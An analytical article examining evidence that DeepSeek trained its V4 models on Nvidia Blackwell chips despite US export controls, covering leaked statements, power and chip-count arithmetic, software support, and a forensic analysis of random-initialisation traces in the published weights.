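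The delivery dates also limit how big the February cluster could have been. If most of the 20,000 arrived between March and May, DeepSeek had the equivalent of fewer than 10,000 Hoppers in February. Liang counts four of Huawei's Ascend 950s as one Nvidia B-series chip, and Epoch AI puts a 950 at about half an H100. A Blackwell is therefore worth about two Hoppers, close to the 2.3 calculated from Nvidia's arithmetic speeds. A cluster of 2,500 Blackwells would count as about 5,000 Hoppers, which is within the limit. If DeepSeek still had the 2,048 H800s it used to train V3, it could have had at most about 4,000 Blackwells. These estimates assume that Liang's total included the Blackwells and left out any chips DeepSeek rented.

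That is compatible with the lower end of the "several thousand" smuggled chips in The Information's report. It would also mean that Blackwells made up a large share of what DeepSeek had, so an informant inside the company could hardly have missed them.

Liang also said that Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950s, which he treated as equivalent to 4,000 B-series chips. He thought this was enough to train a current-generation model, but not a next-generation one. So a few thousand Blackwells would have been enough to train V4.

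Liang also says that DeepSeek trained "V3" on Nvidia chips but largely without Nvidia's software, using a programming language called TileLang instead. TileLang became public only after V3 came out, so the transcript may have the wrong version number, and Liang may have meant V3.2 or V4. If he meant V4, he told investors that DeepSeek had trained it on Nvidia hardware. That conclusion is weak because it rests on a possible typing error in an unverified document, and even then the remark would not show whether the chips were Hoppers or Blackwells.

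### How much power would the cluster need?

A one-gigawatt campus is hard to hide, and people might reasonably expect a secret training cluster to be conspicuous too. The arithmetic suggests otherwise. Suppose that DeepSeek had 2,500 Blackwells, a plausible number for training V4, in eight-chip B200 servers. By Nvidia's maximum of 14.3 kilowatts a server, each chip accounts for about 1.8 kilowatts. If the site met the official target for power usage effectiveness, cooling and other overheads would add up to 20%:

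- 2,500 ÷ 8 ≈ 313 servers
- 313 × 14.3 kilowatts ≈ 4.5 megawatts for the servers
- 4.5 megawatts × 1.2 ≈ 5.4 megawatts in total

One gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, so the cluster would need about 0.5% of the power planned for DeepSeek's new campus. Network switches and storage would add to that, as would extra cooling if the building were inefficient, but the total would still be far below a gigawatt.

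Huawei's Ascend chips are a useful check because they use more electricity for the same work. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a campus in the city whose computers use 221 megawatts and provide as much computing as about 123,000 H100s. That is 1.8 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, before cooling. At that rate, even if DeepSeek had used Ascends for the whole job, the equivalent of 5,000 H100s would have needed only 9 megawatts, or about 1% of a gigawatt.

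The cluster would also be small enough to fit in one hall, since 313 servers at four to a rack fill about 80 racks. DeepSeek could have leased a hall from a company that already ran a data centre in the region and moved its own servers in, without constructing anything. This is compatible with Liang's claim in the transcript that DeepSeek builds all its own clusters, since a company can own and connect its machines in someone else's building. An official could still have called the leased hall DeepSeek's data centre.

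A tenant like that would leave few public traces. It would need no building permit in its own name, and a satellite photograph would show only the landlord's roof and cooling equipment. Epoch AI uses such photographs, along with information about which chips are available, to estimate the capacity of large sites. VNET's campus has 221 megawatts for computing, compared with about 5 for the alleged cluster, yet Epoch AI can say only that the chips there are "possibly" ByteDance's. Researchers would therefore have little chance of identifying DeepSeek as the user of a much smaller cluster.

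The lack of public evidence for a cluster in February is therefore a weak argument against the official's claim. Even a small hall would need someone to maintain the servers, and the maintenance job in Ulanqab could be a sign of one, but DeepSeek would have needed the same engineer for a hall of Huawei Ascend chips.

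## What were the "technical indicators", and did DeepSeek remove them?

The official predicted that DeepSeek would remove the "technical indicators" from its next model but did not explain what they were. In its second story, Reuters described them as revealing DeepSeek's "use of American AI chips", so they may not have been specific to Blackwell.

DeepSeek could use some American chips lawfully. It already had the H800s it used for V3, and in 2025 the US government let Nvidia resume selling China the H20, which is meant for inference. A sign that DeepSeek had used Nvidia chips would therefore not prove that anyone had broken the export controls.

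The clearest indicator would be a written statement, like the one in DeepSeek's V3 report that named the H800. If DeepSeek had written that it trained V4 on B200s, there would be little doubt about the official's main claim, though the statement wouldn't show whether the chips were in Inner Mongolia or Malaysia. But "removal" better describes taking out signs that a model or its software would otherwise carry than leaving a sentence out of a report.

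### Code written for Blackwell

AI companies get the best performance from a chip by using kernels, small programs written for its circuits. Nvidia changes those circuits between generations, so a kernel tuned for Hopper usually needs rewriting for Blackwell. Programmers call the Hopper design SM90 and the design of the B200, a Blackwell chip, SM100.

DeepSeek's public code supported Blackwell well before the interview. Its *DeepGEMM* library, which multiplies grids of numbers, has supported both generations since 20 July 2025. Another library, *FlashMLA*, handles attention, the step that calculates which earlier parts of a text matter for the next token. In August 2025, Nvidia contributed Blackwell kernels to *FlashMLA*, including one for the backward pass, the part of training that calculates how to adjust the weights.

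None of this shows DeepSeek owned any Blackwell chips. Many people who run DeepSeek's models are outside China, can buy Blackwells and want fast code for them. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025), from the organisation behind the model-serving program SGLang, describes Blackwell versions of two DeepSeek libraries about a month before DeepSeek itself updated DeepGEMM. DeepSeek's page for FlashMLA also links to versions for chips from AMD and five Chinese companies, but that is no reason to think DeepSeek trains on all of them.

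The speed measurements on the same page are more revealing. DeepSeek credits Nvidia with the B200 figures for the kernels that Nvidia contributed. It gives no such credit for the B200 speeds of its own sparse attention kernels:

| Sparse attention task | H800 (trillion operations a second) | B200 (trillion operations a second) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a prompt | 640 | 1,450 |
| Generating an answer | 410 | 350 |

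Someone had therefore run DeepSeek's newest code on a B200 by October 2025. It could have been Nvidia's engineers. If it was DeepSeek's, they had access to at least one Blackwell months before the official spoke, but they could have run the tests on a single rented server abroad, and renting was generally treated as lawful at the time. The generating kernel was slower on the B200 than on the older H800, and DeepSeek noted that it was "not really optimized yet". That suggests DeepSeek was not yet relying on Blackwells to serve its models, though it is weak evidence about training, which uses other kernels.

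On 16 April 2026, eight days before releasing V4, DeepSeek updated its *DeepGEMM* library with new code for models like V4. The library's page still listed Blackwell (SM100) chips among those it runs on. If the "technical indicators" were Blackwell support code of this kind, the official's prediction that DeepSeek would remove them was wrong.

### Number formats

Chips calculate with numbers of limited length, and shorter numbers are faster to process but less precise. Hopper chips can use numbers as short as 8 bits (FP8) and Blackwell chips as short as 4 bits (FP4), so a model with FP4 weights could look like it was made using Blackwell chips.

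V4 has such weights. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), explains that the company stores the model's specialised sub-networks in FP4, which make up most of its size. But the procedure it describes doesn't need a Blackwell:

- During post-training, the software keeps a precise 32-bit copy of each weight.
- It rounds that copy to FP4, so that the model learns to tolerate the rounding.
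- It converts the FP4 number to FP8 and does the calculation in FP8.

The conversion loses no information, because FP8 can represent every FP4 value exactly as long as the scale of the numbers doesn't vary too much within a block. DeepSeek checked that its weights met this condition. It could therefore reuse its existing FP8 training software unchanged, and Hopper chips can run FP8 calculations. DeepSeek said it used FP4 to make the finished model faster and use less memory.

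One component, the indexer, does multiply directly in FP4. It chooses which parts of a long text the model should consult. Only a chip with FP4 circuits would get the full benefit, so DeepSeek evidently wanted V4 to run well on such chips. This design choice concerns future users' hardware and would make sense even if DeepSeek had no such chips itself.

The number formats are more useful for judging Huawei's role. DeepSeek trains its models in FP8, which the Ascend 910C does not support natively, according to *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026). DeepSeek has run finished models on the 910C by converting them to another 8-bit format. The newer Ascend 950 series does support FP8, but Tom's Hardware reported in April that Huawei would scale up production only in the second half of 2026. DeepSeek probably began pre-training V4 in 2025, so the use of FP8 makes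 Nvidia chips the more likely choice for that stage. FP8 does not help distinguish Hopper from Blackwell.

### Numerical traces

Chips can also leave traces in the numbers a model produces, because computers round. If a calculator that keeps only three digits adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. Different chips add long lists of numbers in different orders, so they can get slightly different answers from the same model.

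A 2026 paper from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, and the Centre for European Policy Studies notes that these differences are large enough to identify the hardware serving a model from its answers (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*). Such a test would reveal which chips DeepSeek uses for inference, but not which ones it used to train the model.

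A trace of training would have to be in the published weights. Before training starts, software fills the model with random numbers, and their pattern can depend on the chip that generated them. That pattern would be good evidence of the kind of chip used at the start, but not of who owned the chip or where it was, and DeepSeek could have moved the model to other chips afterwards. In November 2026, Will DePue reported finding a trace of this kind in V4, so if the official had it in mind, DeepSeek had not removed it.

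### What DeepSeek disclosed about V4's training

DeepSeek released V4 in preview on 24 April 2026, with its weights and a long technical report. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion for each token, while V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. The report's training section gives the amount of text, the batch sizes and the learning rates but, unlike the V3 report, does not name a chip or give a number of chips or chip-hours.

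The report does mention both Nvidia and Huawei when describing one piece of software. V4's sub-networks are spread over many chips, which constantly exchange data. DeepSeek designed a method that sends data for some sub-networks while others are calculating, so the chips spend less time waiting. It "validated" this method "on both NVIDIA GPUs and HUAWEI Ascend NPUs". It reports speed-ups of 1.50 to 1.73 times for ordinary inference and up to 1.96 times for tasks such as generating practice answers in post-training. DeepSeek published the version written in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system.

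This sentence is easy to misread as a list of training hardware. To validate the method, DeepSeek only had to confirm that it worked on each kind of chip, which it could have done with a few Ascends and a few Nvidia chips of either generation.

Other parts of the report point to Nvidia more strongly. DeepSeek wanted calculations to give identical results in pre-training, post-training and inference, so it replaced Nvidia's standard library for multiplying grids of numbers with DeepGEMM throughout. DeepGEMM's listed requirement is a Hopper or Blackwell chip. DeepSeek also says it made the backward pass reproducible by giving each "SM" (streaming multiprocessor, Nvidia's name for a processing block on its chips) its own store for partial results. The post-training section refers to "our GPU cluster", and earlier the report uses "GPU" for Nvidia's chips and "NPU" for Huawei's.

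These details make it likely that DeepSeek did most of V4's training on Nvidia chips. They aren't conclusive, because DeepSeek could have had a separate set of programs for Ascend that it didn't describe, and engineers sometimes use "GPU" loosely. They are also as consistent with H800s as with B200s.

DeepSeek left out the names of its training chips, but it published many pages of detail about software for Nvidia hardware, which counts against the official's prediction. If DeepSeek was trying to hide its use of American chips in general, it was careless. It may have been hiding only its use of Blackwells, but then the official's prediction was narrower than Reuters' wording suggests.

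DeepSeek also wrote "N/A" beside "Required hardware" in a documentation form for V4. The entry covers the hardware needed to use the model, so it is unrelated to the chips used in training.

### "Optimised for" Ascend or "trained on" Ascend?

The official also predicted that DeepSeek would publicly claim to have trained the model on Huawei's chips. News coverage of V4 can give the impression that it did, but the statements differ:

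| Who | What they said about Ascend |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | It had optimised V4 for Ascend, and validated one method on both Ascend and Nvidia chips |
| Huawei | Its Ascend systems supported V4 |
| Reuters, as Cunningham reports it | Ascend chips had done some of the training |
| Tom's Hardware | V4 was "optimized for" Ascend, and avoided Nvidia by "training on" it |
| Ríos and colleagues | Reports suggested a mix of Nvidia and Huawei chips, but DeepSeek had not disclosed any training on Ascend |

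Huawei made its announcement on the day V4 was released. The headline of Zhang (2026), *DeepSeek-V4 Officially Released and Open-Sourced*, described it as "full compatibility" with Ascend 950 and A3 systems, meaning that V4 runs on them. Cunningham notes that Huawei did not specify which stage of training, if any, had used its chips. Tom's Hardware seems to have switched from "optimised" to "trained" within one article.

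The launch fits Reuters' February report that DeepSeek gave Huawei early access to V4 but not Nvidia or AMD. According to SemiAnalysis, Huawei demonstrated support for V4 from the first day, while Nvidia's own program for running models handled it poorly and AMD's software had problems for the first couple of days. But DeepSeek had also published fast code for Nvidia chips, and Nvidia pointed its customers to instructions for running V4 on both Blackwell and Hopper.

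Could DeepSeek have pre-trained V4 on Ascends anyway? A standard estimate of the work is six operations for each active weight and each token:

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations for V4-Pro

Cunningham used the same formula for LongCat 2.0, a model from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, and got almost the same result. Meituan says it trained LongCat on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham thinks they were probably similar to the Ascend 910B and estimates that training took about 1.7 million chip-days, or 33 days using the whole cluster. A model of V4-Pro's size therefore doesn't require Nvidia hardware.

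DeepSeek probably had far fewer Ascends. In the leaked transcript, Liang put its allocation at 16,000. At Cunningham's rate for the older chips, that many would have taken about 106 days, which is feasible. But Liang was apparently speaking in May, after V4 was released, and it is unclear how many of those chips DeepSeek had received.

Ascend is a more plausible choice for post-training. Much of post-training consists of generating and scoring answers, so it resembles inference, where Ascend's disadvantage is smaller. Cunningham concludes that 16,000 Ascends could serve DeepSeek's customers and do much of its post-training, but that this doesn't establish where the company pre-trained V4.

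Even a successful demonstration of post-training V4 on Ascends would leave that question open, because anyone can start from the pre-trained weights that DeepSeek published. At the end of July 2026, DeepSeek released an improved V4-Flash with the same design and size, whose gains came from extra post-training. If DeepSeek did that extra work on Ascends, it would be evidence about the July version, not the April preview.

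The official's prediction about Huawei has not come true in any statement known to be from DeepSeek, but the official was describing a plan, which DeepSeek may have changed. Once Reuters had reported that DeepSeek would falsely credit Huawei, doing so would have invited scrutiny. DeepSeek may also have found that it didn't need to make the claim, since the phrase "optimised for Ascend" led some journalists to make it themselves.

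### The denial that mentions H800s

According to some accounts, DeepSeek denied using Blackwells and named other chips instead. The earliest known version is in PhoneArena's *Is China's DeepSeek using smuggled GPUs to train its next-gen AI model?* (2025), which reports that the company claimed to be training its next model on Nvidia H800s and Huawei Ascend 910Cs. The article doesn't quote DeepSeek, name a spokesperson or link to a statement, so the denial is known only second-hand.

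It also came before the official's accusation. PhoneArena places Trump's decision to allow H200 sales in the previous week, which dates the article to mid-December 2025. The denial apparently responded to The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* (2025). PhoneArena isn't very precise about that report either. It gives the number of smuggled chips as 2,000 to 2,300, while The Information's opening gives it as "several thousand".

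The claim could be true. By the same formula, pre-training V4-Pro took about three times as much computation as pre-training V3. At the same efficiency, the 2,048 H800s that trained V3 in 54 days could have trained V4-Pro in about 160 days and V4-Flash in another 40 or so. That is slow, but it would fit within the sixteen months between the release of V3 in December 2024 and the release of V4. DeepSeek would also have needed chips for experiments and for serving customers, and Ascend 910Cs could have done some of that work.

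This shows only that DeepSeek could have made V4 without Blackwells. It would still have had good reasons to use faster chips if it could get them, and a denial that nobody can trace to its source is weak evidence that it didn't.

### What DeepSeek's silence is worth

V4's missing hardware details would look suspicious if most developers named their training chips. To measure how common such disclosure is, Ríos and colleagues examined the 4,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in early May 2026. They searched each model's description page, code and any linked scientific paper for signs of particular chips. For more than 40% of the models, they found no public sign of the hardware. Nvidia appeared in 1,581 of the 3,876 cases they counted.

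Leading American companies aren't very open either. The paper notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic discloses which chips it used to train which model. Zhipu AI was the only notable laboratory that Ríos and colleagues could find documenting the use of Ascend for training.

The 40% figure probably makes DeepSeek's silence look more ordinary than it is. The most downloaded models include many small ones whose creators write little about them, while DeepSeek wrote a detailed report and had named its chips before. DeepSeek's change from its own past practice is therefore more informative than an average across thousands of developers.

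But DeepSeek had several possible reasons for the change. When it published the V3 report, it had bought its H800s legally, and the low cost of training was good publicity. By April 2026, American officials were accusing it of using banned chips, and Tom's Hardware had reported pressure from Beijing to use Chinese ones. If DeepSeek had trained V4 entirely on old H800s, admitting it would have disappointed Beijing. If it had rented Blackwells in Malaysia, it might have wanted to protect the supplier, even though the arrangement was probably legal. It would also have kept quiet about smuggled Blackwells, so its silence is only weak evidence of smuggling.

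The audit also gives reason to doubt that V4 counts as silent. Ríos and colleagues treated a reference to CUDA as strong evidence of Nvidia hardware, and DeepSeek repeatedly refers to CUDA in its V4 report.

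## What do DeepSeek V4's published weights show about the chips?

The weights of both V4 models contain traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to an analysis that Will DePue published on 12 November 2026. DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the research group Unemployment Labs, worked from files that anyone can download, so his evidence does not depend on unnamed officials or informants. It concerns the moment when DeepSeek created the models' starting values, before the months of training.

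### How a chip leaves a trace

Training adjusts a model's weights a little at a time, so every weight needs a starting value. Developers use random numbers because if all the weights started out equal, many would receive the same adjustments and learn the same thing.

The numbers look random, but a program calculates them from a single number called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same numbers. PyTorch, a widely used program for training AI models, does this on Nvidia's chips with a generator called Philox.

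A large model has billions of weights to fill, so the chip divides the job among many threads, which are small tasks that run at the same time. Each thread has its own list of numbers, which depends on the seed and on the thread's place in the line. The threads fill the weights in rotation. If there are T threads, element i comes from thread i mod T, which means the remainder when i is divided by T. Here are the first six elements, counting from zero:

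| Number of threads (T) | Element 0 | Element 1 | Element 2 | Element 3 | Element 4 | Element 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | thread 0 | thread 1 | thread 2 | thread 3 | thread 0 | thread 1 |
| 3 | thread 0 | thread 1 | thread 2 | thread 0 | thread 1 | thread 2 |

Element 5 comes from thread 1 when T is 4 and from thread 2 when T is 3. The seed and the threads' lists are the same in both cases, but the numbers are in different positions from element 3 onwards.

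On a real chip, T depends on the number of processor cores, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors. PyTorch uses 2,048 threads per core when it has enough weights to fill, as Owen (2026) explains in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*. This gives each family of chips its own number:

| Chips | Processor cores | Threads | DeepSeek model that matches |
|---|---|---|---|
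| H100 (SXM version), H200, H800 | 132 | 270,336 | V3 |
| B200, B300 | 148 | 303,104 | V4-Flash |
| GB200, GB300 | 152 | 311,296 | V4-Pro |

By the rule in the toy example, element 1,000,000 would come from thread 188,992 on an H800, thread 90,688 on a B200 and thread 66,112 on a GB200.

Other researchers had run into this effect before DePue. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), a paper about checking that a company trained a model in the way it claims, compared random numbers generated from one seed on five kinds of Nvidia chip. The results were identical for lists of up to 40,960 numbers, but at 40,961 an older chip began to differ from the rest. The rotation rule predicts this if the older chip was running 40,960 threads. The researchers solved the problem by generating long lists in shorter pieces. DePue instead used the differences to work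 out which chip had generated the numbers.

### What survives training

Training changes most of a language model's starting values but leaves some almost unchanged. The model keeps a row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, and some tokens never occur in the training text. Training provides almost no signal for adjusting those tokens' rows, so the rows can stay close to their starting values.

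The trace is much fainter in the rest of the model. A trained weight is roughly its starting value plus everything training has added, so the trained weights still correlate slightly with the starting ones. Even a slight correlation can be detected if there are enough weights, because chance alone typically produces a correlation of only about 1/√n across n pairs of unrelated numbers. With 100 weights, that is about 0.1, which would hide a true correlation of 0.01. With 100 million weights, it is about 0.0001, so the same true correlation would be 100 times larger than what chance typically produces.

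*Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026), an unrelated paper published nine months before DePue's report, also found that a model's starting values remain recognisable after training. The researchers trained models from several seeds on about 10 billion tokens and could still match each one to its starting point. They used a different test, and V4-Pro learned from about 3,300 times as much text, so the paper supports only the general idea that starting values leave a trace. The nearly untouched rows are better evidence for V4.

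### The search

DePue did not know which seed DeepSeek had used, so he had to look for it:

1. He chose a candidate seed and a number of threads, and generated the starting values that they would produce.
2. He compared those values with the traces in the published weights.
3. He repeated this for about 6 trillion combinations and kept the one that fitted best.
4. He tested that combination on other weights, which he had left out of the search, without adjusting it further.

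The last step protects against the common mistake of trusting a lucky fit. Anyone who tries trillions of combinations will find one that fits the data fairly well by chance, but that combination should fail on weights that weren't used to choose it.

### Which models matched

V4-Flash matched a chip with 148 cores and V4-Pro matched one with 152, so DeepSeek seems to have had access to at least two types of Blackwell. V3 matched the 132 cores of Hopper chips, which is consistent with DeepSeek's statement that it used H800s. But the method cannot distinguish an H800 from an H200, or a B200 from a B300.

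Four more models from three other Chinese companies matched Blackwell: Kimi K3 and K3.1-Pro from Moonshot AI, MiniMax-M3, and Ling-3.1-flash from Ant Group. K3.1-Pro starts from the same seed as K3 and may be the same model with more post-training rather than a separate case. All four came out in June 2026 or later, which makes DeepSeek's V4 the earliest of the six.

DePue's method is more credible because it does not label every recent Chinese model as Blackwell. The newest models that he could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all matched Hopper. He found no Nvidia trace in LongCat 2.0, which Meituan says it trained on other companies' chips.

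The trace forms at the start of pre-training, so the V4 result also gives a rough date for DeepSeek's use of Blackwells. DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April 2026. If pre-training took two or three months and post-training followed, pre-training had probably begun by January. DeepSeek would then have been using Blackwells before the official spoke to Reuters in February, and perhaps when The Information published its report in December.

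### Could the match be a coincidence?

DePue expresses the strength of each match in sigmas. One sigma, or standard deviation, is the typical size of random variation. In 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the average number of heads is 5,000 and one sigma is 50. Getting 5,100 heads or more, which is at least 2 sigma above average, happens about once in 44 attempts. Getting 5,400 or more, which is at least 8 sigma above average, should happen roughly once in a quadrillion attempts.

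DePue tried 6 trillion combinations, so a result needs a high score to be distinguished from luck. By the standard formula for a bell curve, the best score from chance alone should be about 7.3 sigma. Unemployment Labs gives a slightly more cautious estimate of about 8. Each model's best score is far higher, ranging from 49 to 1,385 sigma, and the weakest single test in the report reached 20.

The score of 1,385 sigma, though very large, is about what a nearly perfect match should produce. A perfect match across n numbers scores about √n sigma. DePue examined 469 rows of V4-Flash. If each row holds 4,096 numbers, a common size, the rows hold 1,921,024 numbers in total, which has a square root of about 1,386. The highest score therefore probably comes from those rows.

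Chance is not a plausible explanation for sigmas this high. But they would be just as high if DePue had found a real pattern and misunderstood its cause, so the checks that test his explanation are more important.

### Testing the method on known hardware

DePue's most direct check was to repeat the first step in creating V4-Flash. He ran standard PyTorch on a B300 with the seed he had recovered and compared the output with the 469 rows from DeepSeek's published file. The B300 reproduced 461 of them with a correlation above 0.99, and 445 of those matched in every bit, according to the Russian news report *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать* (Antipov, 2026). An H100 could not reproduce these rows.

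This is very strong evidence. Hundreds of rows cannot match exactly by accident, and the H100's failure shows that the seed alone does not explain the match. DePue also reproduced all 13 surviving rows of Kimi K3 on a GB200. He has not reported a similar test for V4-Pro, so the case for that model rests on the statistical match and on the evidence from K3 that a GB200 produces the 152-core pattern.

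DePue also tested the method on 24 models whose developers had named their hardware, and the results agreed with what the developers had said every time. One was Nemotron-3 Ultra, which Nvidia trained partly on GB200s and which, like V4-Pro, matched 152 cores.

A score of 24 out of 24 is good, but a method that is wrong 12% of the time would still achieve it about one time in 20. The 24 cases are also not a random sample. Companies that name their hardware may have simpler arrangements than companies that don't, and the check is weaker evidence about Blackwell if most of the 24 used Hopper chips.

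### The AMD alternative

DePue found one other chip that could leave the same pattern, AMD's MI300X. It can be set to use only 148 or 152 of its processing units, and he confirmed that it then spreads the random numbers the same way a Blackwell does.

Nvidia's and AMD's chips get very slightly different answers in one of the calculations that produce the starting values, and he used this difference to tell them apart. In V4-Flash, he found 377 surviving values for which the two answers differ. The published weights matched Nvidia's answer in 363 cases and AMD's in none, which rules out AMD for V4-Flash. The other 14 matched neither, perhaps because training had altered them slightly.

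The same test was inconclusive for V4-Pro and the other four models. DePue considers AMD very unlikely for them, because a company would have had to switch off part of every chip in an unusual way and happen to match one of Blackwell's numbers. That seems right, especially for V4-Pro, because DeepSeek had just used Nvidia chips for its sister model and the company's own description of V4's software also points to Nvidia.

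The US also restricts exports of the MI300X to China, so using it would not have helped DeepSeek much legally. But if DeepSeek had used it for V4-Pro, the official would have been wrong about which company made the chips.

The trace could also be forged, because a programmer could write software that arranges the numbers as a Blackwell would. But DeepSeek had no obvious reason to plant evidence against itself. It would have had more reason to remove the trace, which looks easy for anyone who knows about it. A company could generate the starting values in a different order or overwrite the spare rows before publishing. Fainter traces elsewhere might remain, but DePue's method may work less well on models that companies start training after reading his report.

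### Has anyone repeated the analysis?

DePue published code and samples of the weights. *DeepSeek Blackwell Claim* (Jones, 2026) reports that the package covers five models, including V3, and lets readers rerun the comparisons. Jones had not attempted an independent replication and notes that publishing code is not one. Two days later, Antipov wrote that nobody independent had confirmed all of the findings. No replication or detailed criticism from another specialist seems to have appeared by early December.

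The missing replication is less worrying because the central claim is easy to check. Although finding the seed took trillions of attempts, a sceptic could check it in one by renting a single B300, generating the numbers and comparing them with the file DeepSeek published. DePue would have been taking a foolish risk by inventing a result that so many people could disprove in an afternoon. This reasoning applies best to V4-Flash. The search, the faint correlations and the AMD test are harder to repeat, so an error there could go unnoticed for longer.

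DeepSeek, Nvidia and the US government do not appear to have replied to the report in public. On 16 November, four days after DePue published, the Trump administration announced new rules on renting chips to Chinese companies (Wright, 2026, *The Nvidia Scandal Is Only Half the Story of China’s AI Workarounds*). Wright does not link the two events, and four days is very little time to write an export rule.

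The press mostly accepted the findings and often went beyond them. The headline of Barmann (2026), *Leading Chinese AI Models Were Trained on Nvidia Chips*, presents a finding about starting values as one about training. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* called the report strong evidence that the companies had used Blackwells for training.

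DePue encouraged this by announcing on X that he had "conclusive forensic evidence" that the four companies had built their newest models on Blackwells. In the report itself, he writes more cautiously that the trace supports the conclusion that the models were trained on Blackwells but does not prove it. *DeepSeek i Kimi na układach Blackwell* (2026), an article in the Polish magazine PC Format, reproduces his post but also describes the evidence as only circumstantial.

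### From the starting values to the training

DeepSeek probably didn't start V4 on Blackwells and then train it on other chips, because companies normally do both on the same machines. The training program fills each chip's share of the weights with random numbers and then begins to train. DeepSeek could easily have saved the untrained model and loaded it onto another cluster, but it would have had little reason to. A company with enough Blackwells to start a model would normally want to use them for training too, since that takes longer.

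The 24 known models support this. The hardware developers disclose is usually the hardware they trained on, and it matched the trace of the starting values in every case.

But companies sometimes change chips partway through a model's life. DePue found an example in Kimi K2.7-Code, which Moonshot released six weeks before K3. Most of its weights come from a model that Moonshot started on Hoppers, but a small part matches a B200 or B300. Moonshot apparently took an old model and added a new piece on newer chips. Anyone who saw only the main trace would have concluded that the whole model came from Hoppers.

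Something similar could have happened to V4 in the other direction. DeepSeek could have started pre-training on Blackwells, moved to H800s when it needed the Blackwells for something else, and done some of the post-training on Huawei's Ascends. None of this would have changed the trace. The weights therefore make it likely that DeepSeek used Blackwells for a large part of V4's pre-training, but they don't show how large a part, and they provide no evidence about post-training.

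### How many chips would V4-Pro have needed?

DePue estimated the size of the cluster that trained each model, assuming that the chips that started the model also trained it. His estimate for V4-Pro was 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells. The calculation begins with the total number of training operations, about 9.7 × 10²⁴ by the usual formula of six operations per active weight per token (with 49 billion active weights and 33 trillion tokens).

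Next comes the work that one chip can do. A B200 has a peak speed of 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. DePue assumed that they reach 35% of their peak:

2,250 trillion × 0.35 ≈ 790 trillion operations a second

At that speed, one chip would need almost 400 years. He assumed that the run lasted two to three months:

- In 60 days, one chip performs about 4.1 × 10²¹ operations, so the job needs about 2,400 chips.
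- In 90 days, one chip performs about 6.1 × 10²¹ operations, so the job needs about 1,600 chips.

The published estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 corresponds to a run of eight to ten weeks at this speed. A GB200 can be slightly faster than a B200, which would lower the number a little.

The 35% assumption is reasonable for DeepSeek, whose H800s ran at about 39% of their 16-bit peak when it trained V3. DePue also tested his arithmetic on V3 and got 2,000 to 2,500 chips, close to the 2,048 DeepSeek had disclosed. The match is less impressive than it seems, because the result depends heavily on the length of the run. V3's pre-training is known to have taken about 54 days, but nobody outside DeepSeek knows how long V4-Pro took. If DePue had assumed a run of two to three months for V3, the same formula would have given only about 1,200 to 1,800 chips.

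For this reason, Unemployment Labs also gives a much wider range of 750 to 6,000 chips. About 750 chips would be enough if they ran for three months at 37% of their peak 8-bit speed, which is twice their peak 16-bit speed. DeepSeek would have needed nearly 6,000 if the run took two months and the chips ran at only 14% of their peak 16-bit speed, which could happen if its engineers were still learning to use new hardware.

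Owen notes that DePue has little confidence in these numbers. DePue also seems to have changed them since the report came out. Four days after publication, Antipov gave DePue's estimates as about 3,000 chips for V4-Pro and 12,000 for five models together. The best estimates now in the report add up to between 6,600 and 9,250 for the same five. Even large errors in these estimates would not affect the hardware match, since DePue did not use them to find it.

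For V4-Flash, his best estimate is 1,000 to 1,500 chips. The two V4 models match different types of Blackwell, so DeepSeek could not have trained both on the same chips. If the estimates are right, it had access to a total of 3,000 to 4,000 Blackwells. The Information had reported "several thousand" smuggled chips, and the leaked transcript of Liang Wenfeng's meeting with investors implies that DeepSeek owned at most about 4,000 in February. The three figures are compatible, but they are so rough that their agreement is only mild support.

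V4-Pro's cluster would have cost $140–175 million to buy at about $70,000 a chip. DePue took that price from a Wall Street Journal report about 36,000 Blackwells, costing more than $2.5 billion, that ByteDance was to use in Malaysia. Smuggled chips might have cost more, and renting a cluster for three months would have cost much less.

### Where were the chips?

A B300 generates the same numbers in Inner Mongolia as in Malaysia, so the weights contain no information about where the chips were, who owned them or how DeepSeek got access to them. DePue says his findings do not establish a violation of the export controls. The report notes that Blackwells need an American licence for export to China and that nobody has reported one. That makes a lawful import very unlikely, but DeepSeek could have rented the chips abroad.

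Smuggling chips and using them remotely were both common enough that neither can be dismissed. Together, chips obtained in these ways probably make up almost half of China's computing power for AI, according to Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*.

The types of chip offer a hint about the route, although this is an inference from DePue's results and he does not make the argument himself. Nvidia's B200 and B300 usually come in eight-chip servers, while the GB200 and GB300 usually come in the 72-chip NVL72 rack. The smugglers in The Information's account reportedly preferred the eight-chip servers.

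V4-Flash fits that account well because it matches the B200 or B300, and 1,000 to 1,500 of those chips would fill 125 to 188 eight-chip servers. V4-Pro matches the GB200 or GB300, which fits the account badly because 2,000 to 2,500 of those chips would fill about 28 to 35 of the large racks that smugglers supposedly avoided.

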